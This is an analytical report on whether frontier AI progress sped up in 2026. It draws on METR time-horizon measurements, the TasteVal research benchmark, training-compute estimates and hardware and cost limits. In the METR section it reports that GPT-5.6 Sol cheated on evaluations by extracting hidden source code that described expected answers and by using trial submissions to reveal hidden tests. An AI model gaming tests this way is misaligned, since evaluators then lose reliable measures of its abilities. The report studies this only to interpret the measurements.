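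Suppose the test detects every real doubling, which is a generous assumption, and gives a false alarm 38% of the time when there hasn't been one. An alarm then multiplies the odds of a real doubling by 1/0.38, or about 2.6. A forecaster who gave a doubling a 10% chance before the alarm should raise that to about 23%, and one who started at 50% should go to about 72%.

The test can also miss real changes. The speed-up of April 2024 is the clearest change in the real record, but the test would have missed it because the new rate was 1.95 times the earlier one, just below the threshold of two. A lower threshold would catch it but would also cause more false alarms.

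A more basic limitation for the November models is that a one-off jump from a single oversized training run could also register as a faster trend. The test fits two joined lines, which can represent a jump only as a steeper slope. Ho and colleagues compared a faster trend with no change, but did not simulate a one-off jump.

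## What task-length and research-task measures show

METR's time horizon is a second check on the pace of progress, based on software and machine-learning tasks that resemble AI developers' own work. The frontier time horizon has grown faster since 2024 and seems to have kept up that pace until at least September 2026. However, METR's 2026 measurements are rough because its tasks became too easy for the best models during that year. TasteVal, a newer test of research skill, shows a much larger speed-up that began in December 2025.

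### Why METR's doubling times differ

In January 2026, METR (2026) switched to a larger set of tasks and calculated how quickly the 50% time horizon had been doubling since each of three dates.

| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7-fold |
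| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The rows differ because each trend line starts at a different point. The time horizon barely rose between GPT-4 in March 2023 (3.5 minutes) and GPT-4o 14 months later (about five minutes). It then rose to 60 minutes with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and to 320 minutes with Claude Opus 4.5 that November.

The doubling time between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5 is about 150 days. Starting from GPT-4o leaves out the flat period and gives 93 days. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet gives 113 days, because the steepest part of the rise was already over. A 2024 start gives the fastest rate partly because it comes just before that steep part, when developers introduced reasoning models. The 89-day rate may therefore partly reflect the same one-off jump that appears on the ECI, and when Epoch AI fit METR's data itself, it found a speed-up of only 40%.

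The measured trend also depends on the choice of tasks. With METR's new tasks, the doubling time since 2023 is 20% shorter than with the old ones, although AI progress was the same. METR's task-length estimates fell for older models (by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4) and rose for newer ones (by 55% for GPT-5). METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty and therefore measure a slightly different trend.

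### The March 2026 correction

In March, METR (2026) explained a mistake that had made the newest models' time horizons too long. Its software penalized steep curves when fitting the S-shaped curve behind each time horizon, which made every curve slightly too shallow. For strong models, a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. Removing the penalty cut recent models' 50% time horizons by up to 20% and put Claude Opus 4.6 at 11 hours 59 minutes.

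A 20% cut removes about a third of a doubling, or one month of progress at the 89-day rate. METR calculated that rate before the correction. Scores doubled about six times between GPT-4o and Opus 4.5, so cutting Opus 4.5's score by 20% would lengthen the doubling time by only about five days.

Other choices in the analysis matter more. When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to successes, the model's 50% time horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the altered results were strictly better. Without a few failures on easy tasks, the fitted curve was steeper and fell to 50% at a shorter task length. For the same reason, the 80% time horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours. Leaving out METR's public tasks cut the 50% time horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because Opus 4.6 did very well on a handful of public machine-learning tasks.

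Task lengths are also uncertain. METR timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. About 80% of its estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. The longest estimates are the most likely to be too high, because overestimating a task's length can place it among the longest. METR's rough correction for this would lower the best models' 50% time horizons by about 30%, but METR can't rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%.

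These errors mostly raise the newest models' scores, which makes the recent trend look steeper. In a January note on limitations, a main contributor to METR's original study warned that many readers overstate how precise the measurements are (METR, 2026).

### The forecasts for Mythos Preview

In spring 2026, Todd proposed using METR's 80% time horizon to test whether Claude Mythos Preview represented six months of progress in two months. Time horizons had correlated well with scores on Anthropic's internal index, so he expected the model's 80% time horizon to be about six hours. The 80% horizon is a better test than the 50% horizon because six hours is well within the range of METR's tasks.

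METR measured an 80% time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos Preview, about half the six hours Todd expected but still ahead of the trend. Opus 4.6 had an 80% time horizon of just over an hour, which Todd considered on trend or slightly below. With a doubling every 89 days, the trend would have reached about 1.8 hours by the time Anthropic announced Mythos Preview two months later. Mythos Preview was therefore a little over two months ahead, whereas six hours would have put it about five months ahead. The measured lead is close to the one or two months estimated on Epoch AI's scale, and it supports the view that Anthropic's own index made the jump look larger than it was.

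The test has two weaknesses. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists the model as "Claude Mythos Preview (early)", so METR may not have tested the stronger version that Anthropic's partners received. The result also depends on the choice of curve. Reasonable alternatives raise recent models' 80% time horizons by up to 100%, which would turn three hours into six. The forecast would still fail, because the same alternatives also raise the score of Opus 4.6.

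METR could say only that the 50% time horizon was at least 16 hours, so nobody could test Todd's forecast of about 40 hours or another guess of 87 hours. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tracks the length of cybersecurity tasks that models can complete, judged it too early to call the results of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 a new trend.

### The 16-hour ceiling

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it used until the autumn, none of which takes a person more than 30 hours. Once a model completes most of the longest tasks, a few results can move the estimate by many hours.

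METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and found that it cheated more often than any other public model tested with the same basic software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer, and in another, it used trial submissions to reveal the hidden tests that would judge its work. The model's estimated time horizon depends mainly on how METR counts such attempts.

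| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Going from 11.3 to 270 hours takes more than four and a half doublings, or over a year of progress at one doubling every 89 days. Leaving out the attempts in which the model cheated still leaves its ability uncertain, because METR then has no data for several of the most informative long tasks. Counting those attempts as failures probably understates what the model can do, since it might have solved some of the tasks without cheating.

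METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models, based partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That conclusion may well be right, but we can't use it as evidence that the trend continued, because METR relied on the trend to reach it.

### METR's November 2026 update

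METR published its next set of results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) states that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the frontier time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

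We can compare this with what the three earlier doubling times would have predicted. GPT-6 Astra came out 283 days after Opus 4.5. Starting from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes, the time horizon would have reached:

- about 14 hours if it doubled every 196 days
- about 24 hours if it doubled every 131 days
- about 48 hours if it doubled every 89 days

A working week is about 40 hours, so the result is closest to the fastest of the three rates. It rules out an early return to the pre-2024 pace, unless the new tasks give much higher estimates than the old ones. It also gives no sign of a further speed-up, because 3.6 months is about 110 days. It is far from the monthly doubling that *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* derived from Mythos Preview's score. However, GPT-6 Astra came out in September, so its result can't show whether the November models are above trend.

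Models did much worse on tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The time horizon, like the ECI, may therefore show a faster trend only for work that software can check.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares extrapolations of METR's chart with figures that OpenAI has published about its own real research tasks. From June to October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's models completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly than the extrapolations would predict. Naam argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because software has to score them. METR also cautions that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, and that it measures their length by how long they take a skilled person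 who is new to the project. An employee who already knows the project would often be much faster.

GPT-6 Astra was far ahead of forecasts on another measure, the length of task a model can complete without writing out its reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* gives a rough 50% time horizon of 15 to 40 minutes. Using data up to April 2026, the researchers who designed the test had expected models to pass seven minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. The model solved almost all of the test's tasks, so its true time horizon could be between eight minutes and an hour, but even eight minutes is ahead of the forecast. Because the test excludes written reasoning, the trained model itself must have improved, either through more pretraining or through better training methods.

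### TasteVal

The strongest evidence for a recent change of pace comes from a test of research skill. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) measured part of what researchers call research taste, the ability to choose good problems, design useful experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. The test sets the problem in advance, so it covers only experiments and conclusions.

The test has eight AI research tasks, such as choosing data for pretraining or making a model resist hostile prompts. In each task, the model proposes experiments, and a second AI system writes the code, runs the experiments and reports the results. This second system is always Claude Opus 4.8, so a model can't score higher just by being better at programming. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 AI chip. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who worked with the same second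 system and limits, and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard.

The main score is the compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = chip hours the expert needs / chip hours the model needs

The multiplier is the time the best expert needs to reach a result divided by the time the model needs to reach the same result. If the expert takes 40 hours and the model reaches the expert's final score after 20, the multiplier is 2. If the model's final score is lower than the expert's, the comparison uses the model's score instead, so a model that takes all 40 hours to reach a score the expert had after four gets a multiplier of 0.1. Very weak and very strong models are hard to compare with people directly, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare them with GPT-4 or Claude Opus 5 and convert the result to the human scale.

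They also calculated a performance multiplier, which compares the final results regardless of how quickly each side reached them. On that scale, 0 is a deliberately weak solution and 1 is the best expert's result.

| Model | Release | Compute multiplier | Performance multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | June 2023 version | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 0.12 | 0.37 |
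| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 0.28 | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 0.40 | 0.78 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 0.84 | 1.01 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 1.29 | 1.11 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 2.30 | 1.14 |

Jaffe and Sherburn tried a breakpoint at every release date that left at least three models on each side. The best-fitting breakpoint was 11 December 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2. The compute multiplier doubled every 14.0 months before that date (95% interval 6.6 to 54) and every 3.0 months afterwards (1.7 to 5.0), and the two intervals don't overlap.

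Because a search over dates can find a break by chance, they repeated the search on 3,000 artificial series with no break. Fewer than one in 1,000 showed a break as strong as the one in the real data. The result also held when the method was changed. Without the two newest models, for example, the doubling time after the break was still about three months, and 82% of the resampled data sets still showed a break.

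The fit includes 17 models, 11 of them released on or after the date of the break. This is much better than the single model behind Anthropic's April estimates, and the early line has less data, with six models spread over two and a half years. But the later models cover only nine and a half months, enough for about three doublings, and all come from OpenAI or Anthropic. They also share the same eight tasks, and a model's multiplier often differs by orders of magnitude from task to task, so using other tasks could change the results considerably.

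The pattern looks more like a faster trend than a one-off jump. The multiplier did jump at the break, more than doubling in the 17 days between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. But the two fitted lines don't have to meet, so the later slope doesn't include this jump. The multiplier then rose over many releases, from 0.40 for Opus 4.6 to 2.30 for Opus 5.5, and one unusually strong model would not produce such a steady rise.

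However, the performance multiplier shows no significant break and doubled about every 14.6 months throughout. The two measures can differ because research usually brings smaller improvements over time. Suppose an expert improves a result by only 5% in the second half of the 40 hours. A model that is 5% ahead of the expert at the halfway point has already matched the expert's final result, so its compute multiplier is 2.

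In the published scores, the performance multiplier roughly tripled from o1 to GPT-5.2, while the compute multiplier rose fourfold. From GPT-5.2 to Opus 5.5, the performance multiplier rose by only 63%, but the compute multiplier rose eightfold. Much of the speed-up therefore comes from the fact that each improvement in results now saves more compute. That saving is valuable to a developer short of chips, but it doesn't mean that the quality of the models' research is doubling every three months. The test for a break in performance was not conclusive either, since its best date for a break was also December 2025 but the evidence was too weak to be significant.

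General progress explains little of the break. Before GPT-5.2, each doubling of the compute multiplier came with a gain of 15.7 ECI points, compared with only 4.6 afterwards. At the earlier rate, doubling the multiplier every three months would have required the ECI to rise more than 60 points a year. Models have improved at this kind of research much faster than they have overall, so TasteVal can't show that overall progress has sped up by the same factor.

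The tasks are also easier to check than most research at an AI company. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Opus 4.5's multiplier fell by a similar proportion, which suggests that the trend might be just as fast on messier tasks, even if the multipliers are lower. With only four tasks, neither fall was statistically significant.

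Most of the progress came from tuning and combining known methods. An AI system classified 540 of the models' final solutions and found none with a truly new component. None of the human experts' final solutions contained one either, so the result reflects the tasks as much as the models. Still, if further gains require new ideas, the doubling time could lengthen again.

Jaffe and Sherburn put their result into the AI Futures Model, which forecasts how AI research could speed itself up. They assumed that the new rate continues and that the untested parts of research taste improve just as fast. Under those assumptions, the estimated chance that better research taste alone would make progress feed on itself rose from 51% to 88%. They describe this as a naive extrapolation rather than a forecast.

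### Whether real discoveries have sped up

If AI systems are improving so quickly at research, the rate of discoveries should eventually rise. In August 2026, METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* looked for such a rise in public records from three fields, treating January 2026 as a possible breakpoint. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and METR warns that some mistakes probably remain.

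The clearest change was in software vulnerabilities. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed six in all of 2025 and 39 in 2026 by early August. AI found at least 18 of the 39. Microsoft was disclosing vulnerabilities at about 2.5 times its 2025 rate. Some of the increase may come from greater spending on the search. In the first half of 2026, the number of disclosed vulnerabilities rose by 45% compared with the previous six months, while the number that attackers are known to use rose by only 10%.

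Mathematics has probably sped up too, but the evidence is less clear. The number of new combinatorics papers posted online each month almost doubled, from 377 in January to 743 in July. But the number of papers is a poor measure of their value, and well-known lists of open problems are too short to show a trend. In 2026, AI helped solve three problems from such lists, including the Jacobian conjecture, which Claude Fable helped disprove in three or more dimensions.

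METR found no clear speed-up in optimization, the field most relevant to AI progress, after following seven long-running efforts to make algorithms more efficient. In one, programmers compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. AI has contributed five improvements, but they account for a fairly small share of the total gain. In another, the chess program Stockfish has improved by about 50 rating points a year since 2013, and that rate has not changed recently. METR considers the lack of a clear speed-up surprising because researchers have reported many successes in using AI for such work.

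These results don't necessarily conflict with TasteVal. Opus 5 was the first model in the main test with a compute multiplier above 1, and it came out on 24 July, weeks before METR's records end. Earlier models needed more chip time than the best experts, so there was little reason to expect them to speed up contests in which experts had already found the easy improvements. The records for late 2026 and 2027 will be a better test.

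Public records would also miss algorithms that AI companies keep private. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that METR studied Anthropic's internal research for 11 weeks and estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before.

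## Whether the 2026 models came from unusually large training runs

A large training run can push a model above the capability trend only if it uses more compute than the compute trend predicts. Outside estimates suggest that Claude Mythos Preview was a big increase in training compute for Anthropic but in line with the industry trend. No compute figures are public for the November models, but few developers could have had enough hardware for a run large enough to explain their scores.

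### The compute trend and GPT-4.5

Developers rarely publish how much compute they used. Most figures are outsiders' estimates, based on how many chips a company had and how long it probably ran them. These estimates put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The table extends that figure at fourfold growth a year, the rate used in the earlier examples.

| Model | Release | Outside estimate (FLOP) | Fourfold trend from GPT-4 (FLOP) |
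|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 3 × 10²⁶ | 3 × 10²⁶ |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 5 × 10²⁶ to 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 1.4 × 10²⁷ |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | None public | 3.2 × 10²⁷ |

GPT-4.5 used about 15 times the pretraining compute of GPT-4, which is about what two years of fourfold annual growth would produce. Its score of about 137 on the ECI was also close to trend, roughly two points above Epoch AI's line for non-reasoning models. The real gap may be slightly larger, because Epoch AI included GPT-4.5 when it fitted the line, which pulls the line towards it.

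The reasoning models of the time scored much higher, and their trend line stood at almost 144 when GPT-4.5 came out. Even DeepSeek's R1 scored 139.7. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025), DeepSeek trained R1's base model, V3, with only a tenth of the compute of Llama 3, the next best open model.

GPT-4.5 also gained less than the formula linking compute to capability would predict. A 15-fold increase in compute should add about 11 points, and two years of better algorithms and data should add another 14, but GPT-4.5 scored only about 11 points higher than GPT-4. GPT-4's score is uncertain by several points, and much of the usual gain from better algorithms may have come from reasoning, which GPT-4.5 lacked. Either way, a very large pretraining run did not put OpenAI ahead of much cheaper models that had more RL.

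GPT-5 came out five months later and scored 150, although OpenAI probably used less training compute for it than for GPT-4.5. OpenAI had two good reasons to choose a smaller model. Extending RL on a medium-sized model was then a cheaper way to raise scores than pretraining another giant one. GPT-5 also had to serve a very large number of users on OpenAI's existing chips, many of which were in servers with too little memory to run a giant model cheaply.

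A developer can set a record score with a smaller training run than its last one, so a high score in 2026 is not by itself evidence of a large run.

### How large Mythos Preview probably was

Anthropic has disclosed two facts that bear on the size of Mythos Preview. It put the model in a new class above Opus, previously its largest class, and charged a high price for it. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Mythos 5 cost about half as much as the preview and twice as much as Opus 4.8, so the preview cost about four times as much as Opus 4.8.

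The compute figures are guesses. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, wrote *My picture of the present in AI* (Greenblatt, 2026) just before Anthropic announced the model. He first guessed 10²⁷ FLOP, then lowered this to about 5 × 10²⁶ after working through the hardware. An Amazon data centre project that Anthropic uses had about 500,000 Trainium 2 chips in November 2025, which can perform at most 1.7 × 10²⁷ operations a month. Greenblatt assumed that Anthropic used a third of them for three months and got 30% of their maximum speed:

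1.7 × 10²⁷ × 3 × 1/3 × 0.3 ≈ 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP

Vladimir Nesov, commenting on the article, defended the higher figure. He assumed 300,000 chips running at 40% of their maximum speed, also for three months, and got 1.3 × 10²⁷. The two estimates assume the same maximum speed per chip and differ only in the number of chips and the share of that speed they reached. Both assume 8-bit arithmetic. If Anthropic trained the model in 16-bit arithmetic, which runs at about half the speed, both figures would be about half as large.

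We can estimate a model's size from its training compute. Frontier models usually consist of many specialised blocks, only a few of which process each token. The parameters in those few blocks are called active parameters. Nesov takes 120 training tokens per active parameter as a reasonable balance between model size and data. With the usual six operations per parameter per token, a model with N active parameters needs 6 × N × 120N = 720N² operations to train. N is therefore about 1.2 trillion for 10²⁷ FLOP and about 0.8 trillion for 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

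These figures are large, but the trend predicts about 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP for the industry's largest run by April 2026. Nesov's estimate is almost exactly on trend, and Greenblatt's is about a third of the predicted amount. If Greenblatt's lower figure is right, the model should have scored four points below the industry line according to the formula, but estimates on Epoch AI's scale put it about 1.4 points above. Better algorithms, data or RL would have to account for the difference.

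Mythos Preview may still have been an unusually large run for Anthropic. Nesov guesses that Opus 4, from May 2025, had about 3 trillion total parameters and that Mythos Preview had about 10 trillion. If Anthropic increased the training data in proportion, compute rose by a factor of (10/3)², or about 11. Anthropic's own trend of fourfold annual growth would have given a factor of 3.4 over the same period, so the run was about three times as large as the trend implies. Under the formula, that gives a lead of 4.7 points, not far from the 5.8 points that Anthropic measured on its internal index.

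But this agreement depends on the guess for Opus 4. Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with Anthropic, has put Opus at about 5 trillion parameters. Compute would then have risen only fourfold, which would account for less than one point above trend. Estimates for GPT-5 vary even more. Nesov puts it between 0.3 and 0.9 trillion parameters. Another commenter argues for 2 trillion, because Nvidia's chief executive presented a model of that size whose maximum input lengths matched GPT-5's.

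OpenAI was developing a larger model at the same time, codenamed Spud. Greenblatt expected much of the improvement in both Spud and Mythos to come from larger or better pretraining. Spud was probably GPT-5.5, judging by its timing. If so, two leading companies scaled up pretraining in the same spring, and the public frontier still rose less than two points above Epoch AI's September line. This is what we would expect if the scale-up was part of the trend.

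Greenblatt also expected improvements from pretraining to be especially noticeable outside the tasks that software can check, where RL helps most. Mythos Preview's largest leads were instead in cybersecurity and programming, where software can check most of the work. This is some evidence that RL contributed heavily, but it doesn't rule out a large pretraining run, because RL may work better on a stronger base model, an effect Greenblatt expected to be moderate.

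### What is known about the autumn models

GPT-6 Astra is the 2026 model most likely to have come from a new pretraining run. OpenAI credited pretraining with part of the improvement, and the model's strong results without written reasoning are consistent with that. But neither fact shows that the run was larger than expected from the trend.

GPT-6.2 Astra looks more like a further-trained version of its predecessor. Its training data ends at most seven weeks later. A new pretraining run would probably have overlapped with the previous one and needed its own large set of chips, whereas OpenAI could have added a few weeks of newer data to an existing model with relatively little compute. OpenAI claims better results with fewer output tokens in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. That could come from RL that rewards shorter solutions, though a better base model could have the same effect.

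Anthropic describes Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 as upgrades that produce output up to 30% faster than the 5.1 models. Mowshowitz found no meaningful change in the system card's description of training. He also identified Mythos 5.2 as a variant of "Model 3", one of the unreleased models that METR studied at Anthropic. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October.

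Anthropic's three models came out within about four months, so it more likely trained at least some of them from a shared base than did a separate oversized pretraining run for each. Greenblatt's and Nesov's estimates both allow three months for a single run, using 170,000 to 300,000 chips. If the models do share a base, one large pretraining run could have led to several improved models.

METR has the most direct evidence about Anthropic's compute because the company gave it internal figures on training compute, pretraining and RL. METR was confident that the 1.9-fold speed-up in Anthropic's scores (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) "was not due to an acceleration in the scaling of training compute."

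METR's finding is strong evidence against the simplest one-off explanation, that Anthropic's scores rose faster only because its training runs suddenly grew faster. Mythos Preview could still have come from a much larger run than the model before it, if Anthropic's compute had always grown in large steps. The finding covers only Anthropic, so OpenAI's training compute could have grown differently.

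Outsiders can't check the finding either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended this in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up could show competitors how to go faster, but accepted that withholding them makes METR's work harder to check.

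In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz concedes that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a one-time jump at Mythos Preview with no change in the rate of progress. He thinks the scores of the unreleased models rule this out. If a single oversized training run explained the jump, progress in those later models should have returned to the old rate or slowed down.

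The November models scored about six points above Epoch AI's September line. According to the formula, a training run would have needed 4.5 times as much compute as the trend predicts, or about 1.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, to produce that gap. An outside estimate for OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, which assumes 400,000 to 500,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, puts the largest run it could support in 2026 at about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, so OpenAI would have needed almost four such sites.

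If changes between editions of the index explain half the gap, the remaining three points would still require about 7 × 10²⁷ FLOP, more than the whole Abilene site could provide. OpenAI could have spread a run over several sites, and very large runs may benefit more from new algorithms than the formula assumes. But an unusually large run is hard to reconcile with the hardware estimates unless better algorithms, data or RL also contributed to the gain.

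### Why price is a weak guide to size

A larger model needs more computation and memory per token, so a high price can be a sign of a large model. This is one reason observers thought Mythos Preview was much larger than Opus. But if price followed size closely, Anthropic's later models would have been getting smaller.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) gives a price of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, which Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes as double the price of the Opus models. Fable 5.1 kept that base price, and Fable 5.2 costs 20% less. In seven months, Anthropic's top class of models went from about four times the price of Opus 4.8 to 1.6 times, while its scores rose.

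The price of the Mythos class fell by a factor of about 2.5, and most of that fall could have happened without a smaller model. Epoch AI found that the price of a given level of performance fell at least tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. At that rate, prices halve about every seven months.

List prices also leave out part of what customers pay. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Fable 5.1 kept its base price while Anthropic cut other costs. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) estimates that typical work costs 25% less with Fable 5.1 than with Fable 5.

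The same model can have several prices. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, reports that Fable 5.2 costs twice as much in a mode that produces tokens up to 2.5 times faster. TrustList lists GPT-6.2 Astra at half the standard price for work that can wait and three times the standard price for the fastest service, a sixfold range for the same set of parameters.

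The cost of running a model also depends heavily on the hardware. To produce each token, chips have to read the model's active parameters from memory, and each read can serve many users' requests. Running the model is cheapest when all of it fits in the memory of one closely connected group of chips, with plenty of room left for the requests. Nesov gives an example in which doubling a model's size triples its running cost because it no longer fits. A company can cut the cost of running an unchanged model by moving it to chips with more memory or by storing each parameter in 4 bits instead of 8.

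Competition also affects prices. OpenAI charges the same for GPT-6.2 Astra as Anthropic does for Fable 5.2, though the two models are very unlikely to cost the same to run. Fable 5.2's lower price and higher speed could come from a smaller model, better hardware, more efficient software or a lower profit margin.

Finally, even if we knew a model's exact size, we couldn't calculate its training compute without also knowing how many tokens it was trained on. A model with 100 billion active parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens uses as much compute as one with 50 billion trained on 20 trillion, but the smaller one is much cheaper to run.

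### Whether developers can repeat the step

In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, published on Redwood Research's blog, Greenblatt expected training compute to increase substantially in 2026, mostly for pretraining, and the increase to bring large returns. Such increases are part of the trend if they keep coming, but if 2026 was an unusual opportunity to scale up, progress should slow once developers have used it.

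Chip memory is one reason to think it was unusual. Nesov's rule of thumb is that a model's parameters should take up at most half the memory of the connected group of chips that runs it. At one byte per parameter, the rule gives the following maximum model sizes.

| System | Memory | Largest model it can run efficiently |
|---|---|---|
| Server with eight Nvidia H100 chips | 0.64 TB | 0.3 trillion parameters |
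| Amazon Trainium 2 Ultra rack | 6 TB | 3 trillion |
| Nvidia GB200 rack | 14 TB | 7 trillion |
| Nvidia GB300 rack | 20 TB | 10 trillion |
| Nvidia Kyber rack | 147 TB | 73 trillion |

The move from eight-chip servers to full racks allowed models to be at least ten times larger. Nesov expects companies to install Kyber racks in large numbers only in 2028 and 2029, so a developer that depends on Nvidia may have to wait two years or more for another such increase. Anthropic and Google may not have to wait as long, because Google's newest chips already connect in much larger groups. In April, Anthropic announced that it would expand its use of these chips from 2027.

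Developers can exceed these limits if they accept lower efficiency. DeepSeek, for instance, spreads a single model over dozens of servers. But a model that runs slowly is also slow to train with RL, because it has to work through each task before training can reward the result. Fewer rounds of RL fit into the same few months.

Money is a second constraint. In one projection, a system for the largest training runs cost $4–5 billion in 2024 and costs $22–35 billion in 2026, when it can do about 14 times as much computation. Two more increases by the same factor would bring the cost to about $150 billion in 2028 and $900 billion in 2030. If spending stops growing, further growth in compute has to come from cheaper and better hardware, which increases compute per dollar by a factor of about 2.2 every two years.

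In the formula, a 14-fold increase in training compute over two years adds about 5.3 ECI points a year, while a 2.2-fold increase adds only 1.6. If algorithms and data still contribute 7.1 points a year, total progress falls from 12.4 to 8.7 points a year, a drop of about 30%. Slower growth in compute for experiments could reduce progress further.

Chip supply also limits how long the largest training runs can keep growing fourfold a year. Epoch AI found that the total computing power of installed Nvidia chips doubles every 10 months, or grows 2.3-fold a year. If a developer's supply grows at that rate while its largest run grows fourfold a year, that run would go from using a third of the developer's chips to using all of them in about two years. The limit could come later for the largest developers, which may add chips faster than average, and for Anthropic, which relies heavily on Amazon's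 and Google's chips.

A developer could free up some compute for a single oversized run by moving chips from experiments. Epoch AI found that OpenAI used most of its 2024 compute for experiments rather than final training runs or serving users. Such a run would probably bring only a temporary lead.

Others think parameter scaling can continue much further. They see Mythos Preview as a return to an older pattern, after a period in which developers got most of their gains from RL on existing models. The limit would then be how many advanced chips the world can make, which depends on lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML. One supporter expects pretraining runs with 500 times GPT-4's compute to be possible by 2028, and 5,000 times around 2031. Epoch AI estimated that a national project on the scale of the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme could reach 10,000 times GPT-4's compute.

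Even this optimistic timetable is slower than the old trend of fourfold growth a year, which would bring the largest run to 500 times GPT-4's compute in autumn 2027 and 5,000 times in spring 2029. Parameter scaling can therefore continue for years while adding less to progress each year than before.

Developers can also keep improving a large pretrained model with RL, so Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 may all have benefited from the investment behind Mythos Preview. But in early 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic said they could keep increasing RL compute at the then-current rate for only one or two years before reaching the limits of their hardware. By that estimate, they would reach those limits by early 2027 at the latest.

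METR saw no sign at Anthropic that training compute, experimental compute, data or algorithms would seriously hold back progress over the next 12 months. It was not confident in this conclusion, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation. The conclusion covers the period up to autumn 2027, and the projections of cost and chip memory mostly point to a slowdown from 2028. Hardware limits alone are therefore a weak reason to expect the November models' lead to disappear in 2027.

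## Whether AI is speeding up AI research enough to sustain a faster trend

A faster trend will last only if its cause does. RL has probably used up most of its easy early growth, and hardware costs suggest that compute will grow more slowly from about 2028. The main remaining candidate for a lasting cause is AI that helps build its successors, because each better model could speed up work on the next. METR's evidence suggests that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. This feedback is probably still too weak to keep accelerating progress by itself, but it can support a faster trend while staff and compute keep growing.

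### From faster workers to faster progress

When a company's researchers work four times as fast, its progress speeds up by less than four times. One reason is Amdahl's law, the rule from computer science that speeding up one part of a process can save at most the time that part used to take. If programming takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it ten times faster, the whole job still takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of the original time, so the researcher is 1.8 times as fast. Anthropic has met this limit, as human review became the bottleneck when Claude wrote more of the company's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

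Researchers also need chips to test their ideas, and working faster doesn't give them more chips. Finally, part of AI progress comes from larger training runs, which have to wait for new data centres however productive the staff are.

Greenblatt combined these limits in a simple formula in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*:

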